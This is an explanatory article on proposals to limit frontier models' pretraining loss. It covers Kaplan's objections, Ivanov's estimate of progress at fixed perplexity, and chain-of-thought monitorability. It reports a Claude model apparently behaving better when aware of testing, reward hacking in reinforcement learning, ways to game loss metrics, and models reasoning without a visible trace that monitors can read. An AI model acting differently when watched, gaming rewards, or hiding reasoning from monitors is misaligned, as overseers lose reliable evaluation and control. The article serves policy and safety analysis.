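Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on such text either. This floor is above zero because some choices in any text are unpredictable even to a perfect model. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 nats removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 17 percent if it is 0.30. Pachocki is concerned that close to the floor, a tiny improvement in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

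### Different systems at the same base loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, the first being that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

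The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude and OpenAI losses are not comparable.

| Model | Base loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
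| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same base loss as GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant, but they scored 15.5 and 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The best models' scores on the original index rise by about 16.6 points a year. If the two versions have similar scales, o3's lead over GPT-4o equals roughly 16 months of progress.

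A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan therefore treats loss as a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. The same table also contains support for Pachocki, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both ordinary assistants and the one with the lower base loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems more informative when the models compared have had the same kind of later training.

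Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar base losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, so the similar losses could hide some improvement if the company didn't correct for the change.

The relation between loss and measured ability changed again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, which fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Epoch index sped up much less, so a given fall in loss went with a smaller gain in measured ability than before.

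Researchers at METR have since suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, a gain that benchmark scores include but base loss does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

The faster fall in loss may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation: OpenAI solved some old pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This affects how soon a limit would matter. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At 0.156 nats a year, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, but if the company was catching up on delayed work, that could take much longer.

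### How companies could get around a limit

Kaplan also objects that a company could deliberately make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't choose a product by its base model's loss and a poor figure wouldn't reduce sales. 机器之心 lists several methods from the post, none of which has to weaken the finished system. A company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. It could also leave the training text in a different format from the test text.

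Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is.

A milder trick needs only a line of arithmetic. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.76 and a vocabulary of V tokens, and its developer replaces each probability p with

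> new probability = 0.9 · p + 0.1 / V

The correct token loses at most a tenth of its probability, so the loss rises by at most −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to about 0.865. On OpenAI's scale, that would place the model close to GPT-4.5. But the tokens keep their order of probability, so under greedy decoding the model writes the same text as before. An evaluator with access to the model would detect such a crude change. It would be much harder to prove that a company had chosen an unusual learning-rate schedule to raise the loss.

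Kaplan expects the limit to lead even companies that measure perplexity honestly to build smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning, perhaps adding next-token prediction at that stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to behave badly to get a high score.

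As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went into later training together. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence that more reinforcement learning would do harm.

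Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- a capability index for the finished model
- direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much people remain involved

A company would find it harder to fake a low capability score, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model in its own AI research.

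### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Kaplan's examples show that finished systems with the same base loss can differ, but not how quickly the difference usually grows. Vladimir Ivanov estimated that rate from models with public weights, in the 30 November post that contains the letter-Z example. The sample was every such reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. The remaining 19 models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

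Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a linear formula:

> predicted score = a + b · (base loss) + c · (release date)

Here c is the gain per year when base loss stays the same. Its estimated value was 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year (90 percent interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent (95 percent interval 35 to 75).

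If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on base perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that models would gain about 14 points on the index over two years instead of 27. Ivanov doesn't consider this a reason to reject the proposal, because halving the speed may be better than no slowdown and could even be the right amount.

The estimate also addresses one objection to OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main result was nearly the same for all three. Restricting the sample to one company's models changed the result more, but it stayed within the error bars.

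In the fit, base loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), but this doesn't show what the date stands for. Newer models may have had better reinforcement learning, written longer reasoning or trained on material closer to the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to the leading closed models, especially under a limit that left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. The estimate also assumes that companies don't artificially raise their models' perplexity.

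Another reason for caution is that the sample contains only reasoning models, so the 6.9 points leave out the step from ordinary assistants to reasoning models, the largest jump in Kaplan's table. OpenAI's o3, released within a year of GPT-4o, scored 22 points higher at the same base loss. At 6.9 points a year, that gain would take more than three years. Another change in training methods on that scale could make a limit much less effective than the estimate suggests.

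### Solving tasks without written reasoning

A limit on base loss is better justified if the aim is to keep models easy to monitor. A model's reasoning trace reveals less if the model can do the task without writing its reasoning down. During pretraining, a model has to predict each token immediately, without writing intermediate steps, so a lower base loss may partly reflect how much the model can work out internally.

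The evidence fits this account. OpenAI researchers, with Pachocki among the senior authors, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower base perplexity tend to reason better when they write no reasoning trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's ability to reason without a trace.

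Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, says the evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models. It also estimates that OpenAI's unreleased model could, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes.

Base loss alone doesn't determine this ability either, because a model's design also affects it. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. According to Barlark's summary, it scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one test without written reasoning. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less exceptional. Stopping this ability from growing would probably require halting improvements in perplexity, but that wouldn't be enough.

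Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more without a reasoning trace, but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. Monitors can also examine a model's internal activations instead of its text. OpenAI's study gives some support to both companies' concerns. Better pretraining increases what a model can do without a trace, and reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes in one. A limit on base loss would slow the first change and, if companies responded as Kaplan expects, speed up the second.

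### The base score and retention

A developer measures a base model's perplexity before later training begins, so the figure can't reflect anything that this training adds or removes. If a company further trained two copies of one base model, and one copy lost its ability to answer in Arabic, both would still have the same base perplexity. Measuring the finished models' perplexity would at least test the weights that people use, though instruction tuning often raises perplexity without doing harm.

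The three Claude Sonnet models share a base loss of 0.279, but the newest scored 10.5 points above the oldest on a combined index. That index could rise even if some abilities had declined, just as accuracy can stay the same while individual answers flip. To find out whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still do everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, a tester would have to give both the same tasks and compare the results one by one.
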